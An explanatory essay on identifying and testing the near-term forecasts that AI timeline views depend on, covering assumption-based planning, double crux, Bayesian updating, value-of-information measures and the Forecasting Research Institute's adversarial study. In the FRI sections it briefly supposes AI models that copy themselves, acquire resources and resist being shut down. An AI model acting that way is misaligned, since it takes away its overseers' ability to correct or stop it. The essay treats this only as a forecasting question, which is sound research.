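# Identifying and testing the forecasts that a position on AI timelines depends on

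## What it means for a view of AI timelines to depend on a forecast

A person's AI timelines are their probabilities for when artificial intelligence will reach stated levels of capability, such as doing virtually any job as well as the best humans. Informed people's estimates range from a few years to many decades. People who have to prepare can't wait to see which estimates are right, so some forecasters and researchers look for nearer-term predictions that a long-range view depends on, write them down, and check them as they come due. The method applies whether someone expects powerful AI soon or late. The hard part is working out which predictions a view depends on, because a forecaster can often be wrong about several and still hold much the same view.

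An early case shows the difficulty. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether chess programs would ever be able to beat anyone, and answered no. He speculated that any program that good would have general intelligence and a temperament to match. It might respond to an invitation to play with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

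Hofstadter had given up the premise fifteen months earlier, after Deep Blue won one game in a match that it went on to lose. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* quotes him as saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He now put the boundary at music and literature, which he thought required a soul. *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, was also written after that first match. Davis judged the chess prediction thoroughly disproved, but thought Hofstadter was profoundly right on his deeper point about the power of stepping back from a problem. In a 2013 profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter still said that we can learn nothing from Deep Blue's skill about how people play.

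Hofstadter gave a different account in a 2023 interview, transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. He recalled having thought that machines were hundreds of years from approaching the human mind, and he listed Kasparov's defeat first among the events that had undermined his beliefs, followed by Go programs, machine translation and computer-written poetry. He was looking back about 25 years, so this is weak evidence of how chess affected his views at the time. His remarks in 1996 suggest that it changed them rather little. His forecast was clear and it failed, but he could drop the assumption that connected it to his timeline, that great chess needs general intelligence, and keep his estimate of how far off human-level AI was.

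### The parts of a timelines position

A position on AI timelines has a milestone, a probability distribution over the dates when AI might reach it, and a causal story about how AI gets there. People usually quote only the median, the date by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached the milestone. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario of very fast progress. Later that year, three of its writers gave their medians in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*: 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, 2033 for Thomas Larsen and 2035 for Eli Lifland. They found the scenario plausible but faster than their middle estimate, so a reader who takes the title as their forecast will judge them by the wrong date.

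The milestone in that case is strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. Even this definition is disputed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the rival essay *AI as Normal Technology*, hold that any sort of AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment, so a laboratory could not simply build and announce it. They have also argued that people might be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether someone had built it.

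Forecasters therefore also use narrower milestones. One is the automated coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This is well short of strong AGI, because a company that had an automated coder could still need people to choose research questions.

Other quantities track progress along the way. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model runs. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one scale.

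Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. People easily confuse it with the speed-up of AI research as a whole, which is usually smaller. If programming takes up half of a project's time and AI makes the programming three times as fast, the project finishes only 1.5 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

### The two positions met most often

*AI 2027* expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more and more of the work of building better AI. While people still do part of that work, their part limits the pace of the rest, so research speeds up only moderately and AI remains a tool that spreads gradually through the economy. Once AI does all of it, progress stays continuous but accelerates dramatically, and AI more important than any earlier technology follows soon after. *AI 2027* treats the date as uncertain, but as of 2025 it considered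 this more likely than not to happen within a decade. It accepts that benchmark scores overstate how useful a system is in practice, but considers the gap small enough that tests of research engineering are important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated.

Because AI has its effects when people use it, Narayanan and Kapoor expect conditions outside the laboratory to determine how quickly it changes the economy. They describe four stages between a new capability and a changed economy, each with its own speed limit: developers build the capability, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with it, and organisations and laws adapt. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. They think strong AGI would need a long feedback loop with the real world, which an AI could not shorten by improving its own design. They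 expect many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI for at least the next 50 years. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they predict slow change even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly.

### Load-bearing and associated forecasts

A load-bearing forecast is a checkable prediction whose failure would force a large change in the view behind it. You can test whether a forecast is load-bearing by asking the forecaster what their median date would be if it failed. If the date hardly moves, the view does not depend on the forecast, even if people who hold the view tend to make it.

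High benchmark scores, for example, do little to show which camp is right, though many people treat them as evidence for short timelines. In 2025, both camps thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat expert humans on every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, which they found strange. They wrote that a weak model was no reason to adopt their view, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to abandon it. Their position is therefore associated with forecasts about the next model but doesn't depend on them. It depends much more on their claims about adoption. For instance, they pointed out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. If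 whole industries reorganised themselves around new capabilities within months, that would undermine the core of their account in a way that no test score could.

The terms "load-bearing" and "vulnerable" assumption come from military planning. Around 1990 the research institute RAND was helping the US Army to plan up to 30 years ahead, and found that extrapolating trends toward one likely future worked poorly in very uncertain times. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, proposed starting from the assumptions underneath an existing plan. They counted an assumption as important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. In a later book of the same title, Dewar (2002) changed "important" to "load-bearing" and explained the method with the example of a dinner date. The plan has a load-bearing assumption that the guest is free on Friday. This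 assumption is fairly safe if the dinner is for a spouse's birthday, but on a first date it is vulnerable, meaning that events could well overturn it. Planners should worry most about assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

For each of these they define a signpost, an event or threshold that shows the assumption is broken or badly weakened. If you plan dinner on the patio assuming the evening will be dry, a forecast of rain is a signpost. Dewar and colleagues warned that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead, a caution that applies to using a company's announcements about its own AI. The planner then acts, either to shore up the assumption or to prepare for its failure. Someone testing a belief about AI uses every step except this last one.

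RAND's method is good at finding unstated assumptions. In 1987 Dewar's team found that a proposed Army doctrine assumed the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons, and the Army changed the doctrine to address this. There is less evidence that the method improves plans. Dewar conceded that prevented surprises are hard to count, and the main measure of success in the 1993 report was planners' willingness to use the method.

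Assumption-based planning examines one plan at a time. Double crux is a related technique for disputes between two people, which Sabien (2017) described in *Double crux* for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Suppose one person believes A and another denies it. They look for a second statement, B, that they also disagree about, such that either would switch sides on A if they turned out to be wrong about B. In Sabien's example, A is that middle-school students should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms soften class distinctions by making it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. Ideally B is more concrete than A and easier to investigate. If it isn't, they look for a statement C that B depends on in the same way, and continue until they reach something they can research or test.

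Sabien advises each person to list their own cruxes before hearing the other's, and to check that they would change their minds by imagining B true and then false. The write-up describes the search for cruxes as the part CFAR understands least. It also allows that some people may have no single crux, but something like eight reasons, any five of which would be enough.

People who disagree about timelines often lack a shared crux. Scott Alexander, another author of *AI 2027*, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is not a crux for them, because they think obstacles outside the technology would remain. But they grant that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. Self-improvement is therefore not a double crux by Sabien's strict definition. For people who hold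 their views as probabilities, it is a partial one, because achieving it would change one side's view a lot and the other's somewhat.

### What it takes to falsify a timelines view

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. His model example was Einstein's general relativity, which predicted how far the sun would bend the light of distant stars and could have been refuted by Arthur Eddington's measurements during the 1919 eclipse. Popper added that people must agree beforehand which observations would count as a refutation, a condition that applies directly to forecasting. One counterexample is logically enough to refute a universal law, but Popper accepted that one is never enough in practice because the observation itself may be mistaken, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains.

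A timelines view is harder still to refute, because a probability distribution over dates rules out almost nothing. Suppose one forecaster gives strong AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a second gives it 1%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the first had given that outcome 80% and the second 99%. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if one view is right than if the other is, is 99/80, or about 1.24, in favour of the second forecaster. Someone who started at 50–50 between the two should move only to about 55–45. If strong AGI did arrive by then, the ratio would be 20 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster.

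A missed date is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the outcome of a nearer forecast can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the faster forecaster's view depends on AI having doubled the speed of research at a leading company by the same date. This forecaster gives the doubling a 90% chance, and the slower one gives it 30%. If it doesn't happen, the slower forecaster gave that outcome 70% and the faster one gave it 10%, so the onlooker moves from 50–50 to about 88–12 in favour of the slower view. This doesn't refute the faster view in Popper's logical sense. When people speak of falsifying a timelines view, they can mostly mean only that an observation forces a large revision.

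Real revisions are often smaller. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland had median forecasts of 2028, 2031 and 2031. Within the year, they had made their medians two to four years later because of events and improvements to their model, but they kept the same causal story.

The forecaster can also blame a failed prediction on something other than the theory. Deriving any prediction from a theory requires auxiliary assumptions, about the instruments for example, and one of those may be wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper's answer was to ask whether the revised assumptions produce new predictions that could fail. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws seemed to require, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where the planet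 must be, and found Neptune in 1846. Popper contrasted them with Marxists who blamed counter-revolutionaries for the survival of capitalism and predicted nothing new. A forecaster who blames a missed date on late chips can follow the astronomers' example by stating what should happen within a year of the chips' delivery.

Computer chess also provides an example from the optimists' side. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within a decade, but it took four decades. Simon later explained that he had not foreseen that machines would reach human level through brute-force calculation rather than the selective search that people do. He was right that it would happen, but wrong about when and largely wrong about how. Hofstadter's retreat in 1996 passed Popper's test better than it might seem, because in saying that music and literature required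 a soul, he named something else that computers should fail at.

Both of the main positions on timelines leave their holders ways to avoid being proved wrong. Those who expect an early acceleration can move it back a year or two at a time, and each delay will count only slightly against their view if they had given it a fair probability. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of their thesis as almost tautological to those who share it, and they decline to offer dated scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios are meaningful only within the rival worldview. Yet they also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, and that strong AGI developed and deployed within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. That is a real test of their view, but the result would come too late to help anyone choose between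 the two positions.

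## How to find, word and rank the forecasts that matter

A test that gives a result sooner has to be about an earlier step in the causal story. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events, has developed methods for finding such tests and measuring how much people would learn from them. FRI applied these methods to the risk of AI causing a human catastrophe by 2100, but they work the same way for the date of a milestone.

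### The procedure

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 24 people, most of them AI experts, about which events would change their minds. Lessons from those interviews help with several of these six steps.

1. Write out the causal story one link at a time. Someone who expects an automated coder by 2030 might write that companies will keep adding computing power, that models will therefore manage longer programming projects, that they will manage them in a company's own untidy code as well as in tests, and that programmers will then stop checking most of the results.
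2. For each link, ask what you should see if it holds, and by when. McCaslin and colleagues asked people to brainstorm events that were at least 10% likely and would change their estimate a lot, then to pick the best. Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events over likelier and duller ones. The interviewers had planned to ask about 2030, 2050 and 2070, but those dates did not suit people who expected fast progress.
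3. Estimate how probable the same observation is if the rival view is right. Ask someone who holds that view, if you can. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, suggests borrowing the other person's breakdown of the problem and putting your own probabilities into it.
4. Keep the observations to which the two views give clearly different probabilities. Growing spending on computing power may be essential to the fast story, but if the slow story includes it too, seeing it won't help anyone choose between them.
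5. Write the resolution criteria: a deadline, a threshold, a source of data and someone to rule on doubtful cases. FRI's question writers considered several versions of each question and imagined how each could come out "yes" when the underlying idea was false, or "no" when it was true. They also adjusted thresholds that made one answer almost certain.
6. State the revision in advance. Write down how probable you think a "yes" is, and what your estimate for the milestone will be after a "yes" and after a "no".

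Your present estimate must equal the average of the two revised estimates from the last step, each weighted by the probability of the answer that leads to it. Suppose you give an automated coder by 2030 a 10% chance, give some 2027 result a 50% chance, and say that the result would raise your estimate to 40%. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 50% chance of a 40% estimate already puts your present estimate at 20% or more, not 10%. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (FRI, March 2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran this check on 647 sets of forecasts and asked people to revise any that failed, but six sets never passed.

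People don't always revise their estimates as they said they would. In the same project, participants who were worried about AI often expected new policies to change their estimates very little. Yet three of the eleven lowered their estimates during the eight weeks and gave policy responses as the reason. Writing down the expected revision beforehand doesn't prevent this, but it lets other people notice the discrepancy.

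### A worked example

Suppose A gives an automated coder by 2030 an 80% chance and B gives it 20%. They consider a possible result in 2027: an AI agent completes at least half of 50 unpublished programming projects, each of which would take a skilled programmer a week. Both think this result has a probability of 0.9 if the automated coder is going to arrive by 2030, and 0.3 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, A's estimate after a success is

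(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.72 / 0.78 ≈ 92%.

The same calculation gives the other entries in the first two rows here.

| | Starting estimate | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 92% | 36% |
| B, who agrees with A about the test | 20% | 43% | 3% |
| B, who thinks a success is 85% likely even if the milestone is missed | 20% | 21% | 14% |

If they agree about the test, the gap of 60 percentage points between them becomes 49 after a success or 33 after a failure. One good test leaves a lot of disagreement in place because it changes both people's odds by the same factor. A starts at 4 to 1 in favour and B at 4 to 1 against, so A's odds are 16 times B's. A success multiplies both people's odds by 3 (0.9/0.3), and a failure divides both by 7 (0.7/0.1). Either way, A's odds are still 16 times B's. The gap in percentage points narrows only because both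 people have moved toward the same end of the scale, and it takes several results to bring them close together. After three independent successes of this kind, A would be at 99% and B at 87%.

Now suppose B instead thinks AI will probably complete the projects in 2027 whether or not an automated coder is near, because each project has a clear written specification and most of the work inside a company doesn't. B therefore gives success a probability of 0.85 even if the milestone is missed. A success now moves B from 20% to 21%, and a failure moves B to 14%. A still goes up to 92% after a success, so the gap between them grows from 60 points to 71.

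A and B could have agreed on every word of the resolution criteria and still ended up here. To settle anything, they must also agree beforehand on how probable the result is if the milestone is coming and how probable it is if it isn't. Real opponents have often found this the hardest part to agree on.

### Measuring how much a question is worth

Most people who try this will have more candidate questions than they can follow, so they need a way to rank them. The usual measure is value of information (VOI), which Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define as the expected reduction in entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question to which you give probability *p*, it is

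H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

This is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0% or 100%. If *q* is the probability that the test succeeds, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are your estimates after a success and a failure, then

VOI = H(*p*) − [*q* H(*p*₁) + (1 − *q*) H(*p*₀)].

A starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty. A success, which A considers 78% likely, would leave 0.39 bits. A failure would leave 0.95 bits, more than A started with, because it would lower A's probability from 80% to 36%, which is closer to 50%. The weighted average is 0.51 bits, so the VOI for A is 0.21 bits, or 29% of the most A could learn about the milestone. For B, the VOI is 0.18 bits if B accepts the agreed likelihoods. If B thinks a success is 85% likely anyway, the VOI is only 0.003 bits, and B has practically no reason to wait for the result.

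The likelihood ratio shows how far an answer would move you if you got it but, unlike VOI, leaves out how likely you are to get it. Suppose A and B consider whether a leading AI company will dismiss all its programmers in 2027. They might give this a 1% chance if an automated coder is coming by 2030 and a 0.01% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 100 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 for a success on the programming projects. But the dismissals will almost certainly not happen, and A and B would learn almost nothing from their absence. The VOI for A is therefore about 0.002 bits, roughly a hundredth of the programming test's.

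Rosenberg and colleagues use the term "red flags" for events like the mass dismissal and separate them from cruxes, which they rank by VOI. A list of red flags is worth keeping because noticing one takes little effort. But a forecaster with time to follow only five questions would learn more from questions with high VOI.

VOI depends on whose probabilities go into it, so the same question can have a high VOI for one person and none for another. FRI also tried combining one side's revisions with the other side's probability that the event will happen, which shows how much each side expects the other to learn. If A thinks B will be more surprised than B expects, they have something to bet on.

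All these calculations rely on people's own statements about how they would revise. Dai and colleagues avoided that by using a prediction market, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. They had language models write questions that would resolve within 30 days and bear on a larger question in the market, then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before and after each answer. The strongest of the eight models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (both since superseded), did only slightly better than a baseline that used random times. The method needs an active market on the larger question. Market prices also move for other reasons, so the method works better for scoring many questions on average than for judging one.

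### Measuring whether a question would bring people together

A question with high VOI for both sides may still leave them as far apart as before. FRI therefore has a second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer. If U is the milestone and C is the test result, then

VOD = D(U) − [*p* × D(U given C) + (1 − *p*) × D(U given not C)].

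D is the size of the disagreement. For two people with probabilities *a* and *b*, it is the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

D = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log[(1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)] + *b* log(*b*/*a*) + (1 − *b*) log[(1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)],

with logarithms to base 10. This simplifies to the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the difference between the logarithms of the two people's odds. The weight *p* is a compromise between their estimates of how likely C is. To get it, you turn each person's probability of C into odds, take the square root of the product of the two odds, and turn the result back into a probability.

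The disagreement between A and B starts at 0.72. If they agree on the likelihoods, it falls to 0.60 after a success and 0.40 after a failure. The compromise probability of a success is 62%, so the VOD is 0.20. If B thinks a success is 85% likely anyway, the disagreement rises to 1.18 after a success and falls to 0.12 after a failure, and the VOD is −0.27. The wording of the programming test is the same in both cases, but in the second, A and B should expect to disagree more once they have the answer. FRI calls a question with a negative VOD a divergent crux.

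The compromise probability is the weakest part of the measure. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the chance that AGI will arrive at 99% and Bob puts it at 1%. Both put the chance of doom at 60% if AGI arrives. If it doesn't, Alice still says 60%, while Bob says 0.4%. Their disagreement about doom, which measures 1.28, would vanish if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.5 if it didn't. The formula uses a 50% chance of AGI, which neither believes, and produces a VOD of 0.52. Yet Alice is nearly certain that the disagreement will vanish, while Bob is nearly certain that it will grow. A high VOD can therefore result merely from two people being confident of opposite outcomes.

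### Fixing the side assumptions beforehand

Someone who loses even a well-chosen test may keep their theory and blame an auxiliary assumption instead (the Duhem–Quine problem again). A's prediction about the programming projects might assume that new data centres open on schedule, that the company running the test uses its best model, and that the agent has enough time and money to finish.

How much a failed forecast should lower confidence in the theory behind it depends on how sure the forecaster was of everything else the forecast assumed. Suppose success in 2027 is certain if A's causal story is true and the data centres open on time, and has a 30% chance otherwise. A gives the story an 80% chance of being true, independent of the schedule. If A was 90% sure the data centres would open on time, a failure should lower A's confidence in the story to 29%. If A was only 50% sure, it should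 lower it to 67%. After a failure, a forecaster can therefore keep most of their confidence in the story by saying they had always doubted the schedule, and they may sincerely believe this.

A and B can avoid this problem by settling the assumptions before the result comes in. A can write down a probability for each one, so that any doubts A raises later have to match that record. Or they can make the forecast conditional, so that the test is void unless the named data centres are running by June 2027. Each condition adds another way for the test to end without a result, so A and B should include only the few that matter most and agree that no other excuse will count.

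Scientists who design tests for rival theories have faced the same problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of competing theories of consciousness plan experiments together. An experiment often tests one theory directly, while the others yield predictions only with the help of auxiliary hypotheses, so their supporters have little confidence in those predictions. When the researchers insist that every theory must make a prediction, they may test something peripheral to all of them.

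The programming test has this weakness. It bears directly on A's story about capabilities, but if B's view is mainly about how slowly companies adopt new tools, B can predict the result only by adding assumptions, and the result doesn't test B's actual claims. A fairer programme would pair this test with a question about adoption that B is willing to answer confidently.

### Vague wording and worn-out benchmarks

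Dai and colleagues give three possible questions for predicting an American recession. The first, "Will the U.S. economy show signs of weakness?", is useless because nobody can say what would count. The second, whether the Democrats will win the House of Representatives, is clear but only indirectly connected with a recession. The third, whether investment in AI data centres will level off or shrink within six months, is both clear and relevant. Forecasts about AI are often as vague as the first question, as when someone predicts that AI will "transform" programming.

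The definition of the automated coder is hard to test because it depends on what a company would rather give up, a choice no company is likely to face. A and B would have to agree on a substitute, such as a survey of the companies' engineers, before they could say whether A's 80% was right. They should also say whether the milestone is reached when such a system becomes possible or only when someone builds it.

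Even a clear question can mean different things to the two sides. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the question "Will an AI resist being shut down?" People who expect dangerous AI may picture a system holding out against governments, while others may picture a harmless incident that technically meets the criteria. The two groups will then report very different revisions to their forecasts, even if they would react identically to the same event.

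Fine print can have a similar effect. In the same project, FRI asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070, not counting anything AI produced outside human control. One participant took such growth as a sign of powerful AI and would have become more worried. Another took it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and would have become much less worried. It helps if each side describes the most likely way for the answer to be "yes" before forecasting, because this exposes such mismatches early.

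A forecast can also come true in a way that makes it meaningless. A prediction in 1980 that a publisher would soon bring out a book written by a computer would have come true by 1984, when *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* appeared, credited to a program called Racter. The book's rambling prose was interesting mainly because a computer had produced it.

Benchmarks have a subtler version of this fault. People choose a benchmark because, among humans, doing well on it correlates with an ability they care about, but that correlation may not hold for AI. Hofstadter wrongly expected it to hold for chess. A person who passes the bar exam can usually learn to practise law, but GPT-4 passed it in 2023 while still inventing facts and losing track of long arguments.

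A measure can also change as AI improves. Suppose a forecast concerns the share of open bug reports that an AI can fix. Once AI is good at fixing bugs, people will use it to fix the easy ones, leaving only the hard ones open. The AI's score could then fall while its ability rises. Freezing the list of bugs would prevent that, but the solutions may then end up in the training data for new models. A sealed set of new tasks avoids both problems for a while. It also helps to write down what the benchmark is supposed to represent and to check it against a second measure, such as whether programmers accept the AI's work without knowing who did it.

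### Questions that overlap

In the worked example, three successes raised B from 20% to 87% only because they were independent. If the three tests all measure the same skill, so that an AI that passes one always passes the others, the second and third successes add no evidence and B should stay at 43%. Most real cases fall in between. A forecaster who counts five related benchmark results as five separate confirmations will therefore become overconfident.

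McCaslin and colleagues dealt with this by asking forecasters about combinations of answers to four questions at a time, such as "yes" to the first two and "no" to the others. Forecasters estimated how likely each combination was and how likely the final outcome would be if it happened. Four questions have 16 possible combinations, so the work grows quickly, but the estimates show which questions tend to come out the same way and what each one adds to the rest. Someone working alone can do a simpler version by asking, for each new question, how much its answer would change their forecast if they already knew the answers to the others.

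Combining questions can also help. An AI that completes week-long projects in a test is weak evidence of an automated coder. So is a company that stops hiring junior programmers, since it might be doing so to save money. If both happened at the same company in the same year, they would be harder to explain without an automated coder. McCaslin and colleagues thought that most of the very best questions probably combine conditions in this way, though a question with more conditions is less likely to come out "yes" and takes more work to understand.

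### What a broad view depends on

A and B each have a definite opinion, but many people don't, and some think nobody should. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should hold neither short nor long timelines, but spread their probability over a wide range of dates. Ord's milestone is AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. Ord's median date for this is 2038, with an 80% chance that it falls between 3 and 100 years away.

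Smart, informed people still disagree about AI timelines. To hold a narrow range of dates, you would have to think it very unlikely that people as well informed as you see things more clearly than you do. Many of them also come from other fields, with evidence and habits of thought that no single person can fully judge. The experts' own forecasts are broad too. Even Kokotajlo, whose median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, had an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050. Kokotajlo's single most likely year was 2028, but with only a 27% chance of such AI arriving by then.

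This is a good argument against a narrow forecast made on weak evidence. It is harder to say what would count against a broad forecast, because almost any arrival date would fall within its range. Ord doesn't name an observation that would count against his. But his view depends on some claims that people can check.

One assumption is that the experts are disagreeing about the same thing. Ord acknowledges that they use different definitions, and the forecasts in the essay concern different milestones, from automating remote work to doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Some of the spread in their dates must come from these differences. If forecasters gave dates for one carefully worded milestone and the spread shrank a lot, their disagreement would be a weaker reason for breadth. There would still be some reason for it, because each expert's own range is wide.

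Another premise is that the disagreement will last. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us. But Ord also reports that since 2023 Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later, while Ege Erdil, a researcher with much longer timelines, has moved his earlier. If the two forecasts kept converging, the premise would weaken.

The most useful check is whether people with broad views revise them. Suppose C can't decide between A's and B's views, and gives an automated coder by 2030 a 50% chance. If C accepts the agreed likelihoods, a success in the 2027 test should move C to 75% and a failure to about 13%. The VOI for C is 0.30 bits, more than for either A or B, because C starts out more uncertain. A success should also make C trust A more than B. A thought a success was 78% likely and B thought it was 42% likely, so C should raise the weight on A's view from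 50% to 65%. Someone with a broad view should therefore care more about near-term tests than partisans do. If C's estimate stays at 50% whatever the result, it is no longer based on weighing the evidence on both sides.

Shorter-term forecasts can also show that someone's ranges are too wide. About 80% of outcomes should fall inside a forecaster's 80% ranges. If nearly all of them do, and most land close to the middle, the forecaster knows more than the ranges suggest. Checking this takes dozens of forecasts. Even then, someone who is too cautious about next year's benchmark scores might still be right to be unsure about the 2030s.

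## Conditional forecasts collected from opposing groups

FRI has tried these methods on people who strongly disagree about AI. In April and May 2023 it paid 11 people who were worried that AI would destroy humanity, and 11 who thought this very unlikely, to spend eight weeks looking for events that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in 2024 and a journal version in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

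The forecast at issue was the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning that humanity goes extinct or collapses for at least a million years. Someone can expect powerful AI soon and still think it will be safe, so the project can't show directly which forecasts a timelines view depends on. But the participants also considered events that often come up in arguments about timelines, such as AI writing reliable software or speeding up economic growth, and FRI recorded how much each side thought each event mattered.

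### Eight weeks of argument

Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. All 11 had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction in an earlier FRI tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. FRI found them partly through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

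The sceptics began by reading the case for worrying about AI. Participants then argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

From start to end, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Even this small convergence owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because of policy responses. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

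Misunderstanding alone doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. In a final survey, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and people's summaries of their opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents wrote. Some participants still complained of being misunderstood, and a person can summarise an argument without having absorbed it. But if ignorance of the other side's case had been the main problem, eight weeks of discussion should have narrowed the disagreement more.

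The participants and FRI proposed about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that people answered in about ten minutes each and four that they spent about an hour on. The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic gave it 1%.

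Resolving even this question should close only about 5% of the disagreement. FRI calculated this for every pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant and used the median pair, who started at 0.2% and 22.9%. If METR finds these abilities, the gap between them will grow to about 30 percentage points, because the concerned participant will become much more worried and the sceptic hardly more worried at all. If METR doesn't find them, the gap will shrink to about 19 points. Both participants thought this second outcome was more likely, so on average they should end up about one point closer.

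This result is partly due to the choice of main question. Sceptics who started at 0.1% could not expect large revisions without contradicting themselves. The answers were also due by 2030, 70 years before the date in the main question. A 2027 result is much stronger evidence about whether an automated coder will arrive by 2030 than about an outcome in 2100. The 5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much a good near-term test could narrow a dispute about timelines.

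Another finding probably does apply to timelines. Among the questions due by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether its own side would change its mind. If at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend) halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%. The median sceptic's estimate would not change, and this question was the most likely to push the two groups further apart. Rosenberg and colleagues think people treated a change of mind among those they trust as a sign that good new evidence had appeared. People who disagree about timelines also trust different experts, so a question about what those experts will say in 2028 is unlikely to resolve much of their disagreement.

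Rosenberg and colleagues attributed part of the remaining gap to different habits of thought. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics preferred historical precedent and doubted that long chains of reasoning predict the future well. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s summary on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned this. One pointed out that it isn't a general difference in worldview unless the concerned group reasons the same way about other subjects. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue for it step by step, because they can't rely on precedent. If so, the concerned group's style of argument follows from its position and is little evidence of how its members think in general. FRI's data can't separate these explanations, because everyone in the project was arguing about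 AI.

### What mattered less than people expected

The table shows some of the questions closest to the debate over timelines. Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate: if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
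| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 33% / 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 20% / 5% | 21% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
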